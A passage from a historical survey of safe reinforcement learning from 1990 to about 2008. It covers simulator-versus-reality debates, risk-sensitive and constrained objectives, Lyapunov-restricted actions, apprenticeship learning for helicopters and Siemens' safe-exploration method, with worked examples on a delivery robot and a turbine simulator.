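Their solution depended on whether a policy learned in a simulator would work outside it. Mataric and Rodney Brooks, a leading advocate of building physical robots, held that results from simulated robots are misleading. In *Real Robots, Real Learning Problems*, Brooks and Mataric (1993) discussed how effective various learning methods were on real robots and classified them partly by how much structure the designer builds in. Brooks had written in *The Role of Learning in Autonomous Robots* that learning from no previous knowledge is very difficult for a real robot and that its designers usually know a lot that it does not need to learn.

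Other roboticists had similar experiences. *Learning in Autonomous Robots*, a summary of a 1996 workshop, explains that the meeting focused on real robots to find out why algorithms that succeeded in simulation did not seem to work well on physical machines. It attributes the problem to an unpredictable world and inaccurate sensors and motors. Millán also thought simulations were useful but "not enough". These critics were concerned with whether the results held for real robots, and following their advice meant doing more of the learning where a robot could be damaged.

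Grefenstette and colleagues had already tested the problem in 1990 by training in one version of their simulator and using another as a stand-in for the real world. In the first version, the missile always started at the same distance and speed, aimed straight at the plane. In the second, its distance and speed varied by up to 20%, and its aim varied too. Plans that SAMUEL learned with the fixed start worked well with that start but much worse with the varied one. SAMUEL could exploit the fixed start, for example by waiting three steps and then turning hard right, which fails if the missile is faster than usual.

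Plans from the varied simulator worked well in both versions, although SAMUEL took longer to learn them. The researchers found a similar effect when they added sensor noise so large that a missile's true heading of 66 degrees might appear as 90. Plans learned without noise did poorly with noisy sensors, while plans learned with noise did no worse with perfect ones. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that if a simulator cannot match reality, it should be less regular than reality.

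This gave both sides some support, since it confirmed that a robot can learn false things from a simulator but also offered a remedy, an early version of the varied training that Liu describes in recent robotics. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* collects other suggestions from the period, such as basing the simulator on measurements from the physical robot and calibrating it through tests on that robot. All these remedies still leave some testing to be done on the physical robot. Both versions in the 1990 experiment were also simulations, so it could not reveal differences that nobody had thought to include. Schultz and Grefenstette admitted in 1993 that their robot simulator did not properly model communication delays or some of the noise in the real sensors.

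The Navy group's two robots were Nomad 200s, the same model as Millán's TESEO, which learned on the real machine in minutes. The risk of damage to an indoor robot of this kind was therefore small enough that a researcher could reasonably choose either method. The group also had in mind vehicles that would be harder to recover after a mistake. At a 1991 symposium on unmanned submersibles, which have no operator on board and no cable to pull them back, Schultz had presented work on learning to avoid collisions.

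## The first papers on risk and failure during learning, 1993 to 2005

While roboticists in the 1990s protected their machines with hand-written code, a few researchers began to design learning algorithms that took failure into account. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto, Roderic Grupen and Christopher Connolly warned that exploration "might have unsafe, or even catastrophic, results". They wanted to make learning practical on expensive hardware, and therefore thought a learner should meet some minimum standard from the start, "a topic not addressed by prior RL research". Barto was one of the field's founders and had co-written the 1983 pole balancer paper.

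Several more papers followed over the next twelve years, addressing two different problems. Some made the learner fail less often while it learned. Others changed the learner's objective so that its finished policy would take fewer risks, but did not limit how often it failed during learning. García and Fernández later organised their survey around much the same division, separating work that changes the objective from work that changes exploration.

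### Mixing two safe rules

Singh and colleagues wanted a robot to get from any point in a building to a goal as fast as possible without touching a wall. They gave it two complete navigation rules, each of which would keep it off the walls by itself, and let it learn how to mix them. The usual approach would have let it choose any acceleration at any moment, including one straight at a wall.

Both rules send the robot downhill on an imaginary landscape laid over the floor plan, with the goal at the lowest point. The landscape solves Laplace's equation, which on a grid means that the height of each point is the average of its neighbours' heights. No point can be lower than all its neighbours if it equals their average, so there are no hollows where the robot could get stuck. The two landscapes treat the walls differently. One (the Dirichlet solution, $\pi_D$) pushes the robot straight away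 from a wall, while the other (the Neumann solution, $\pi_N$) guides it along the wall. The robot's action in state $s$ is

$$a = [1-k(s)]\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s), \qquad 0 \le k(s) \le 1,$$

and Q-learning chooses the mixing number $k$. If $k$ is 0.8 beside a wall and both rules push equally hard, the robot moves four parts along the wall for each part away from it. No value of $k$ points into the wall, so the robot can pick $k$ at random and still not steer into anything. This holds strictly only for a robot that can change direction instantly. One with limited acceleration can still slide into a wall if it is going too fast.

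The test was a simulation of a robot in two rooms joined by a corridor. A learner that chose its own accelerations needed more than 20,000 trials to perform as well as the mixing learner did after 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times. Singh and colleagues give no crash count for the mixing learner, so how much safer it was is unknown. The simulated robot apparently carried on after a crash, since each trial ended only when it reached the goal.

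The learner that could choose its acceleration freely eventually found a solution that was 6% better, because some good paths are not mixtures of the two rules. Singh and colleagues thought this a fair trade-off for many problems. They also wanted to correct the impression that RL must work with low-level actions and is therefore "hopelessly slow" for practical use.

### The worst case

In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994), Heger objected that nearly all RL work judged a policy by its expected return. Decision theorists knew that an average can be a "treacherous" guide and had proposed many alternatives, but Heger wrote that most RL researchers had not concerned themselves with the subject.

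In a small example MDP, a robot must deliver a parcel by one of three routes. The ledge is the fastest and earns 100, but the robot falls off it 5% of the time. The ramp earns 80, with a 1% chance of a fall. The road earns 60, with no chance of a fall. A fall scores −100 and ends the episode.

| Route | Average return | Worst return | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 90 | −100 | 5% |
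| Ramp | 78.2 | −100 | 1% |
| Road | 60 | 60 | 0% |

A learner that maximizes the average return takes the ledge, while one that maximizes the worst possible return takes the road. If the robot's owner accepts at most a 2% chance of a fall, the best choice is the ramp.

Heger chose the worst-case criterion. Written for rewards, its values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \min_{s':\,P(s' \mid s,a) > 0}\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right],$$

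where the minimum runs over every state that could possibly come next. The probabilities matter only if they are zero. If the robot fell off the ledge once in a billion trips, this criterion would still reject the ledge.

Heger's version of Q-learning finds these values without knowing the probabilities. It starts with estimates that are too high and after each step applies

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right\},$$

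so an estimate can fall but never rise. An ordinary Q-learner with a fixed learning rate can go back to an action that once broke it, but Heger's learner would remember a single break for ever.

It still has to experience that break, however. Suppose the delivery robot uses this rule and always takes the route with the highest estimate. After trying each route, it prefers the ledge and keeps using it until it falls, which takes 20 trips on average. It then uses the ramp until it falls there too, after an average of 100 trips, and then settles on the road, where it never falls. Falling exactly twice is much better than what a learner that maximizes the average would do, which is to keep falling about 50 times in every 1,000 trips. But if the first fall destroys the robot, the worst-case criterion has not helped it.

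### Risk-sensitive MDPs

Researchers in operations research had already studied compromises between the average and the worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, trace an early formulation to Howard and Matheson in 1972. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode, the risk-sensitive objective is to minimize

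$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\theta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[C],$$

where the approximation holds for small $\theta$. The exponential makes a large cost count for much more than several small ones. When $\theta$ is close to zero the objective is just the average cost, and as $\theta$ grows it approaches the worst case.

We can apply this to the three routes by treating a return of 100 as a cost of −100 and reversing the sign of the result. With $\theta = 0.01$, the ledge is worth 72.3, the ramp 75.1 and the road 60, so the robot takes the ramp. With $\theta = 0.05$, the ledge and the ramp are worth less than zero, so the robot takes the road.

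The objective has a drawback when the learner discounts later costs. After $t$ steps, the discount has multiplied all remaining costs by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect as multiplying $\theta$ by $\gamma^t$. The best policy therefore becomes less cautious over time, so a fixed rule for each state is no longer enough. Coraluppi and Marcus also found that changing $\theta$ is generally a poor way to trade the average against the worst case. They proposed limiting the worst-case cost and minimizing the average cost within that limit.

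All these objectives concern the return, so they reduce danger only if the return reflects it. They also apply only to the policy the learner ends up with. A computer that already knows every transition probability can find a risk-averse policy without taking any risks, but a learner that has to discover the probabilities by trial and error may take many risks while learning.

### Caution where the model is uncertain

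In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider looked for a way to avoid even the first failure. The typical case was a production line that runs slowly and safely. Its managers want it to respond faster but cannot accept losing much production while a program learns how.

Schneider's learner builds a model of the system from data and then plans with it. Other learners of this kind treated the model as correct, although it usually isn't early in learning. Schneider wrote that "there may be no harm" in this for simulated or software systems, but that real, physical systems often have catastrophic states the learner must avoid even while learning. None of the other papers here contrasts physical systems with simulators so directly.

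Schneider took the remedy from Feldbaum's dual control, keeping the caution and leaving out the probing. For each state and action, the model returns a whole range of possible next states, which is narrow where there is plenty of data and wide where there is little. The planner then computes the cost $V(x)$ of finishing the task from state $x$ by

$$V(x) = \min_u \left\{ L(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right] \right\},$$

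where $L(x,u)$ is the immediate cost of action $u$, and the expectation covers every next state $x'$ that the model considers possible.

The task was to move the simulated cart of 1983 quickly over a long distance without dropping its pole. The planner was given in advance a penalty of 1,000,000 for leaving the permitted range of states, which allowed the pole to lean up to 1 radian (57 degrees). Suppose the model predicts that a push will make the pole lean 0.2 radians. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the pole is practically certain to stay within the limit, but if the standard deviation is 0.4 radians, the chance of exceeding 1 radian in either direction is about 2.4%, which adds about 24,000 to the push's expected penalty. That is nearly twice the total penalty from the learner's first run, so the learner would choose a push whose result it could predict more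 precisely.

Before any of this, Schneider needed a controller that could balance the pole. Two one-second runs with small random pushes gave 20 data points, enough to design one. This controller produced 50 more data points near the balanced position, and then the learner took over.

| Controller | Data points used | Cost of moving the cart 17 units |
|---|---|---|
| Simple balancing controller | 20 | failed |
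| Planner that trusts the model | 50 | failed |
| Cautious planner, first run | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, second run | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, third run | 272 | 6,270 |

The two planners that started with 50 points had the same data. The one that treated its model as correct failed because its plan took the pole far outside the conditions the data covered. On its first run, the cautious planner never let the pole lean more than 0.13 radians, about 7 degrees, and overshot the target to avoid braking hard. That run provided data on slightly faster movements, so the planner could move faster on the next one. It did not drop the pole on any of its three runs.

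Unlike Heger's method, this one protects the system during learning. It needs a working controller and a list of disasters, both supplied from outside the trials. It also needs the model's estimates of its own uncertainty to be accurate. Schneider treated the model's errors at successive steps as independent, while admitting that they are highly correlated, so a plan could go wrong in the same direction several times in a row. Researchers still pursue the same aim with related tools. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) use Bayesian methods to keep the number of safety violations within a bound at every point of training.

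### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Neuneier and Mihatsch, who worked at Siemens, were interested in investment. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), they wrote that they thought Heger's criterion was too strict, because an investment manager who followed it would never invest. They also pointed out that nobody could turn the exponential objective into a learning algorithm that works without a model.

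Their solution was a small change to Q-learning. The ordinary algorithm adjusts its estimate in proportion to the surprise

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a),$$

which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. Neuneier and Mihatsch multiply positive surprises by $1-\kappa$ and negative ones by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. With $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. With $\kappa = 0.5$ a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 the policy approaches the worst-case policy. Negative values make the learner seek risk.

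For the ledge, the estimate settles at the value where the weighted surprises cancel:

$$(1-\kappa) \times 0.95 \times (100 - Q) = (1+\kappa) \times 0.05 \times (Q + 100).$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, this gives 72.7 for the ledge and 74.7 for the ramp, while the road stays at 60, so the robot takes the ramp. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the values are 0, 51 and 60, so it takes the road. Changing $\kappa$ alone can therefore lead the robot to choose any of the three, but the owner can't tell from the method which $\kappa$ corresponds to a 2% chance of a fall.

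Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the algorithm on an artificial share whose price tended to rise between 1 and 2 but became more likely to crash as it rose. As they increased $\kappa$, the learner bought shares in fewer situations. With $\kappa = 0.9$ it bought in only five, and under the worst-case criterion it never bought, because the price could always fall. They also simulated 10,000 investments from a risky starting point with each of three policies. The policies with $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.4$ made fewer losses than the ordinary one, and their gains were not significantly different.

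The method does not limit losses during learning, but this application did not require it to. Neuneier and Mihatsch assumed that the investor was too small to affect the market, so a program could train on historical prices without risking real money. A robot cannot learn to walk from recorded walks in the same way, because its own actions affect what happens next.

Mihatsch and Neuneier published a longer account in 2002. Later researchers also used objectives of this type to help policies cope with changed conditions. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an ordinary learner that performs much worse when the length of the pole changes.

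### A limit on the probability of failure

Peter Geibel treated risk as the chance of entering a failure state, not as a property of the return. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) introduced an algorithm that keeps this chance separate from the reward, and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) developed it further. Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating example was a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to subtract a penalty for an explosion from the yield when human lives are at stake. With a large penalty, the owner also wouldn't know how likely an explosion was.

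They define the risk of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ as

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = P(\text{the learner enters a failure state} \mid \text{it starts in } s \text{ and follows } \pi),$$

and look for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk is at most some limit $\omega$. If an episode ends at the first failure, the total cost $\sum_t c_t$ is either 0 or 1, so its average is exactly this probability. The problem is therefore a case of *constrained RL*, in which the learner maximizes reward while keeping a separately measured cost below a limit.

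Constrained MDPs came from operations research, where Eitan Altman published a book on them in 1999. In the standard form, the goal is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$ while keeping $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]$ at or below $d$. If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve this by linear programming. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The numbers must be non-negative, and for every state $s'$ they must satisfy

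$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. This just says that the learner can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$.

With $n$ states, the linear program has $n$ of these equations and one limit on cost, so it has a best solution in which at most $n+1$ variables are above zero. Each state the learner visits needs at least one such variable, so if it visits them all, only one state can have two. The best policy therefore needs to choose at random in at most one state, between two actions, as Feinberg and Shwartz showed in 1996. Under a 2% limit, the delivery robot does best by taking the ledge on a quarter of its trips and the ramp on the rest. Its risk is then $0.25 \times 5\% + 0.75 \times 1\%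 = 2\%$, and its average return is 81.15, compared with 78.2 for the ramp alone.

Geibel and Wysotzki wanted an algorithm that needed no model, and they considered only policies without random choices, because these are more predictable. Their learner keeps one table of estimates for return and another for risk, and chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\xi\, Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the estimated risk. The weight $\xi$ starts at zero, so the learner first looks for the policy with the least risk, which for the delivery robot is the road. The algorithm then raises $\xi$ in steps until the risk exceeds the limit. With the three routes, the ramp overtakes the road when $\xi$ passes about 0.0005 and the ledge overtakes the ramp at about 0.0034, so the algorithm would stop between the two and choose the ramp.

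They first tried the algorithm on a simulated grid of 36 squares, with failure squares along two edges and one of the two goals right beside them. The robot went in a wrong direction on 21% of its moves. When the chance of reaching a failure square was limited to 13%, the policy with the best average return exceeded the limit from two starting squares, while the algorithm's policy stayed within it from every non-failure square.

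The main test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow close to 0.8 while random inflows raised and lowered the level, which had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The learned controller was allowed a 10% chance of breaking these limits, and its average squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.02, compared with 0.0484 for an existing analytical method. However, the learned controller could react to the tank's level, whereas the analytical method fixed every outflow in advance. When the learned controller could not react to the level, its deviation was 0.0622, worse than the analytical method's.

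The tank also shows that a controller can be dangerous without any risk of a poor return. The reward depended only on the outflow, so a controller that always chose 0.8 would get a perfect score every time, even if the tank overflowed. Its return would have no variance, and its worst case would be as good as its best. Geibel and Wysotzki ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on the tank with many values of $\kappa$, and it always found the perfect outflow, regardless of the danger. A designer could fix this by adding a penalty of the right size for overflow.

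Geibel and Wysotzki's method does not protect the learner during learning either, because its risk estimates start to change only when the learner enters a failure state. The critic of 1983 likewise learned nothing until the pole fell, and its prediction of failure was the same quantity as Geibel's risk, apart from its sign and discount factor. To learn how likely an explosion is, the algorithm would have to cause explosions in chemical plants or in a simulation of them. Hans and colleagues criticised this weakness in this line of work a few years later.

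### Actions that cannot go wrong

Barto returned to the subject with Theodore Perkins in *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the same 2001 conference as Geibel's first paper. Perkins and Barto (2002) gave the full version in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that exploring "may itself be costly or dangerous", and that most RL algorithms guarantee nothing about the quality of control during learning. They listed elevator control, which Barto had worked on, and backgammon among RL's successes on problems "where safety is not a concern or is easily achieved".

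Their method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a standard tool of control engineering. It assigns a number $L(s)$ to each state, like a height above the target, and the designer shows that the system always moves downhill. Perkins and Barto's idea was to give the learner only actions that go downhill. Let $T$ be the set of target states, and let $L$ be positive everywhere outside it. Suppose that from any state outside $T$, every available action either reaches $T$ or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$. Then the system reaches $T$ within

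$$\left\lceil \frac{L(s)}{\Delta} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. If it had not arrived by then, $L$ would have fallen to zero or below, which is impossible outside $T$. The proof says nothing about how the learner chooses, so it covers a beginner, an expert and a learner that acts completely at random. If the system is itself random and each step has only some minimum chance of going downhill, a second theorem guarantees that it still gets there eventually, provided $L$ has an upper limit.

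They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to swing up and balance. The motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum had to swing back and forth and build up energy. With the angle $\vartheta$ measured from upright, the energy is

$$E = 1 + \cos\vartheta + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\vartheta^2.$$

The pendulum's energy, $E$, is 0 when it hangs still and 2 when it is balanced upright and still. The energy changes at a rate of $\dot\vartheta u$, where $u$ is the motor's torque, so a push in the direction of motion always adds energy. Perkins and Barto designed two controllers that push this way, one twice as strong as the other, and let the learner switch between them once a second. The Lyapunov function is $2 - E$. When the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top. The energy can never go above 2, which on a real machine would rule out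 dangerously fast movements.

They compared this learner with three others that had more freedom. All four used epsilon-greedy exploration with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the experimenters stopped any trial that lasted 900 seconds.

| What the learner could choose | Average of first ten learning trials | Longest learning trial | Average at the end, without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers that add energy | 25.4 s | 34.6 s | 21.0 s |
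| The same, plus constant pushes either way | 35.8 s | 80.9 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant pushes only | 62.1 s | 171 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller, no energy limit | 317 s | 900 s | 18.7 s |

The most restricted learner was by far the most reliable at first, but it ended up about 12% slower than the freest. The pendulum gains very little energy when it is nearly stationary, so the fastest strategy sometimes pushes against the motion to reverse the pendulum's swing sooner, which the restricted learner could not do. Singh and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 1993. Adding the energy-raising controllers to a longer list of actions did not make the second learner reliable. In tests without exploration, it sometimes failed to reach the top within the time limit.

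Epsilon-greedy's random choices could not harm the most restricted learner, because every action available to it was safe. That protection came from the designer's knowledge of the pendulum. Perkins and Barto acknowledged that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find, and that a proof about an idealised system is useful only if the real one behaves similarly. Their approach suits tasks such as reaching a target, staying near it or following a path. In 2018, Chow, Nachum and colleagues combined Lyapunov functions with constrained MDPs to protect a learner during and after training (*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

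### Learning without reincarnation

By 2002 the problem was familiar enough to have its own symposium, on safe learning agents. Law's master's thesis at McGill University, *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2005), described a typical RL agent as "blind to the risk of actions during learning". Such an agent learns over "multiple reincarnations", which Law noted are rarely possible in real life. Law had in mind robots that explore other planets or clean up toxic waste, and programs that recommend medical treatment.

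Law changed the way the learner picks actions to explore, and left its estimates of the return alone. Each action gets a risk score that combines the reward it is expected to bring immediately with the entropy of its outcomes,

$$H = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \log P(s' \mid s,a),$$

which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as it becomes harder to predict. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.20 for the ledge, 0.06 for the ramp and 0 for the road. Entropy alone would be a bad guide, because a route on which the robot falls 95% of the time has the same entropy as one on which it falls 5% of the time. The expected reward tells them apart. The learner then weighs the risk score against the long-term value of the action, and can be made cautious or adventurous by changing the weight.

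In simulated grids with a cliff, this learner could do better during training than several standard exploration methods, including one that favours the least-tried actions. Law tested it both with a correct model of the grid, which included the cliff's location from the start, and with a model the learner had to build from its own experience. In the second case, the learner had to fall off the cliff before it could estimate the chance of falling.

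## Safe exploration becomes a named problem, 2005 to 2015

In 2005, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng at Stanford University were working with a radio-controlled helicopter that a single fall could destroy. They proposed learning without any deliberate exploration. Over the next ten years, other researchers named the problem, wrote formal definitions of it and surveyed the research, though they mostly tested their methods in simulation.

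### Learning from a pilot

RL controllers were already flying helicopters by 2005. In *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Kim, Jordan and colleagues fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics, then used it to train a controller to hover and fly several competition manoeuvres. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (2004) describes the same procedure for flying upside down. In both cases, the trial and error happened in a simulator built from recorded flights of the real helicopter.

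Someone still has to fly the helicopter to make the recordings, and the model is reliable only under conditions the recordings cover. The leading theoretical method for filling the gaps was E³, an algorithm that steers the learner towards poorly modelled states until it has an accurate model of everything it can reach. One of its two designers, Satinder Singh, had warned in 1993 that exploration could be catastrophic.

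Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that E³ would deliberately fly a helicopter into conditions that make it crash, and might blow up a chemical plant. Their own first helicopter crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of the flight envelope by hand, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This strained the rotor head until it disintegrated in mid-air.

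In their own method, a pilot first demonstrates the task. A program fits a model to the recordings and uses RL to find the best policy for that model. The engineers then fly this policy on the real helicopter. They stop if it does about as well as the pilot. Otherwise, they add the recording of the flight to the data, fit a new model and try again. Every policy they fly is their best current attempt at the task, so they never fly just to collect data.

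The proof that this works rests on a bound for the model's errors. Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $H$ real steps, and $\hat U(\pi)$ the total that the model predicts. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are off by at most $e$ for a certain set of states and actions, and the policy has at most a probability $\eta$ of leaving that set. Then

$$|U(\pi) - \hat U(\pi)| \le H^2 e R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max},$$

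where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. With 100 steps, a maximum reward of 1, $e = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the prediction is off by at most 2, out of a possible total of about 100. The model can be completely wrong about states the policy rarely visits.

The pilot's flights provide plenty of data on the states the pilot visits, so the model predicts the pilot's score well. The program could always choose to copy the pilot, so the policy it picks must have a predicted score at least as high. If that policy does much worse than the pilot in the air, the prediction was wrong, and the bound implies that the policy had a real chance of entering poorly modelled states. The recordings from those states then improve the model. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is good enough.

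That limit can be enormous. Abbeel and Ng give a formula for it in tasks with finitely many states. For a toy task with ten states, two actions, ten steps and a maximum reward of 1, the formula allows more than seven trillion unsuccessful policies before the learner comes within 1 point of the teacher with 90% confidence. Real learners should need far fewer, but the theorem guarantees only that the failures, which might be crashes, will end.

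The case for the method's safety was therefore mostly practical. Abbeel and Ng expected a policy that tries to fly well to be gentler than one that tries to gather information. They had flown many dozens of such policies, and none had "deliberately jerked the helicopter back-and-forth" as the pilot had, though they don't say how many had crashed. The pilot need not be an expert, because even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the states a good policy would visit.

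The Stanford group then taught helicopters aerobatics. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported the first autonomous flip, low-speed roll and two kinds of funnel on a real radio-controlled helicopter, again after a pilot had flown it to collect data for the model. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) added "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, which their helicopter learned from a pilot's demonstration of simpler flips. They list the 2005 work among the advances that made these flights possible.

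### The Siemens gas turbine

An industrial plant often has no expert who can demonstrate near-optimal control. Researchers at Siemens, where Neuneier and Mihatsch had worked on risk-sensitive investment, wanted a learner that could explore such a plant by itself. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues set out to "define and address the problem of safe exploration".

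Earlier simulations had shown that RL could optimize complex industrial systems, including gas turbines, with a feasible amount of data. Hans and colleagues wrote that once a learner interacts with a real production system, the question arises of how to keep its exploration from damaging the plant. This is fairly direct evidence that simulation had let researchers put off the question, at least at Siemens.

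They gave two reasons for setting aside the risk criteria of Heger, Neuneier and Mihatsch, and Geibel: first, that these methods either assumed known dynamics or tolerated failures during exploration, and second, that they become ordinary RL when every action has only one possible result. The second reason holds for the worst-case and weighted-surprise methods, because without randomness the worst case is also the average. It applies less well to Geibel's method, whose limit on the probability of failure would still rule out a high-reward policy that was certain to fail.

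Hans and colleagues call a transition *fatal* if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$. They then sort states by what can still happen from them:

- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition from there.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that could be fatal or lead to a supercritical state.
- Every other state is *safe*.

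For a car near a cliff, going over the edge is fatal. The car is in a supercritical state if it is moving too fast to brake in time, and in a critical state if it can still stop but one more push on the accelerator would make that impossible. A safe policy takes the car from any critical state back to a safe one without a fatal transition, and never itself takes the car out of the safe states. Safe exploration is possible only if such a policy exists and the learner starts in a safe state.

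### A turbine that is already lost

BurnSim, the simulated turbine on which Hans and colleagues tested their method, shows why supercritical states matter. More fuel means more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$. At each step, the controller lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. If the new fuel level is $f'$, the new humming and the reward are

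$$h' = \max\left(2f'h,\; \frac{f'}{5}\right), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \left(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

and a reward below −1 is fatal. Humming grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5, because each step then multiplies it by more than 1.

Suppose the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 1. The reward for being in this state is $4 \times 0.81 - (0.82/5)^2 = 3.21$, which looks excellent. If the controller now cuts the fuel at every step, the following happens:

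| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2 × 0.85 × 1.00 = 1.70 | 2.89 − 0.09 = 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2 × 0.80 × 1.70 = 2.72 | 2.56 − 0.26 = 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 × 0.75 × 2.72 = 4.08 | 2.25 − 0.62 = 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2 × 0.70 × 4.08 = 5.71 | 1.96 − 1.24 = 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2 × 0.65 × 5.71 = 7.43 | 1.69 − 2.13 = −0.44 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2 × 0.60 × 7.43 = 8.91 | 1.44 − 3.09 = −1.65 |

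The sixth step is fatal, and no other sequence of actions would save the turbine. If the controller kept the fuel at 0.9, the fatal transition would come on the fourth step. If the humming had started at 0.7, cutting the fuel at every step would have kept the reward above −1, with a minimum of −0.83. The rewards in the two starting states are 3.23 and 3.21, so a learner that used only its current reward could barely distinguish a turbine it could still save from one it could not.

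### The safety function and the backup policy

The learner therefore needs to look ahead before it tries an action. Hans and colleagues gave it a *safety function*, which estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then handed control to a backup policy. For the first fuel cut in the table, the correct value is −2.76, because the reward keeps falling until the fuel reaches 0.5. The learner would reject this action even though its immediate reward is 2.80.

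Designers can rarely write down a safety function in advance, so the learner estimates one from experience by fitting a curved surface to the lowest rewards it has observed in similar situations. It has to extrapolate because it must judge actions that no one has tried. The method's safety depends on how accurate these extrapolations are, and Hans and colleagues list estimating the extrapolation errors as one of the problems they had not solved.

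The backup policy takes over when the learner enters an unfamiliar state and has no action it can consider safe. Many plants already have a basic controller that can do this job. Where there is none, the designer can compute a backup policy from recorded data with

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[r,\; \max_b Q_{\min}(s',b)\right].$$

Heger's criterion uses the worst possible total reward, so a large enough reward later can offset one terrible step. This equation uses only the worst single reward, which no other reward can offset.

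Even with both components, Hans and colleagues thought the learner should explore outwards gradually. It starts at level 0 and tries every action there that the safety function allows. A new state reached by exploring gets a level one higher, but a state passed through under the backup policy does not. The learner moves to the next level only when it has nothing left to try at the current one. It also has to find its way back to states with untried actions, whereas in a simulator a reset could return it to them. To get it back, the researchers used either a search through a map of the states visited so far or a second RL problem that gave a reward for arriving.

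They ran two experiments. In one, the backup policy was a simple rule that raises the fuel if it is at 0.4 or below and lowers it otherwise. In the other, they computed the backup policy from 324 steps of a teacher's control. After exploration, they used two methods to learn a final policy from the collected data:

| Method for the final policy | Simple backup rule, search on a map | Backup policy from a teacher, route planning by RL |
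|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration (Q-learning with a neural network on stored data) | 1.166 | 1.166 |

The numbers are average rewards per step, and the best possible average is 1.166. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition. On its own, the simple backup rule would end up alternating between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45, for an average of 0.725, so safe exploration improved the average reward by about 60%. In the second experiment the learner explored a smaller area because the backup policy, learned from so few steps, was less safe, and the safety function ruled out more actions as a result.

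The results are good, but BurnSim is an easy case for the method because its state has only two numbers and an action in a given state always has the same result. Hans and colleagues named high-dimensional problems as another open question and said they aimed to apply the method to a real plant.

### Safety as a way back

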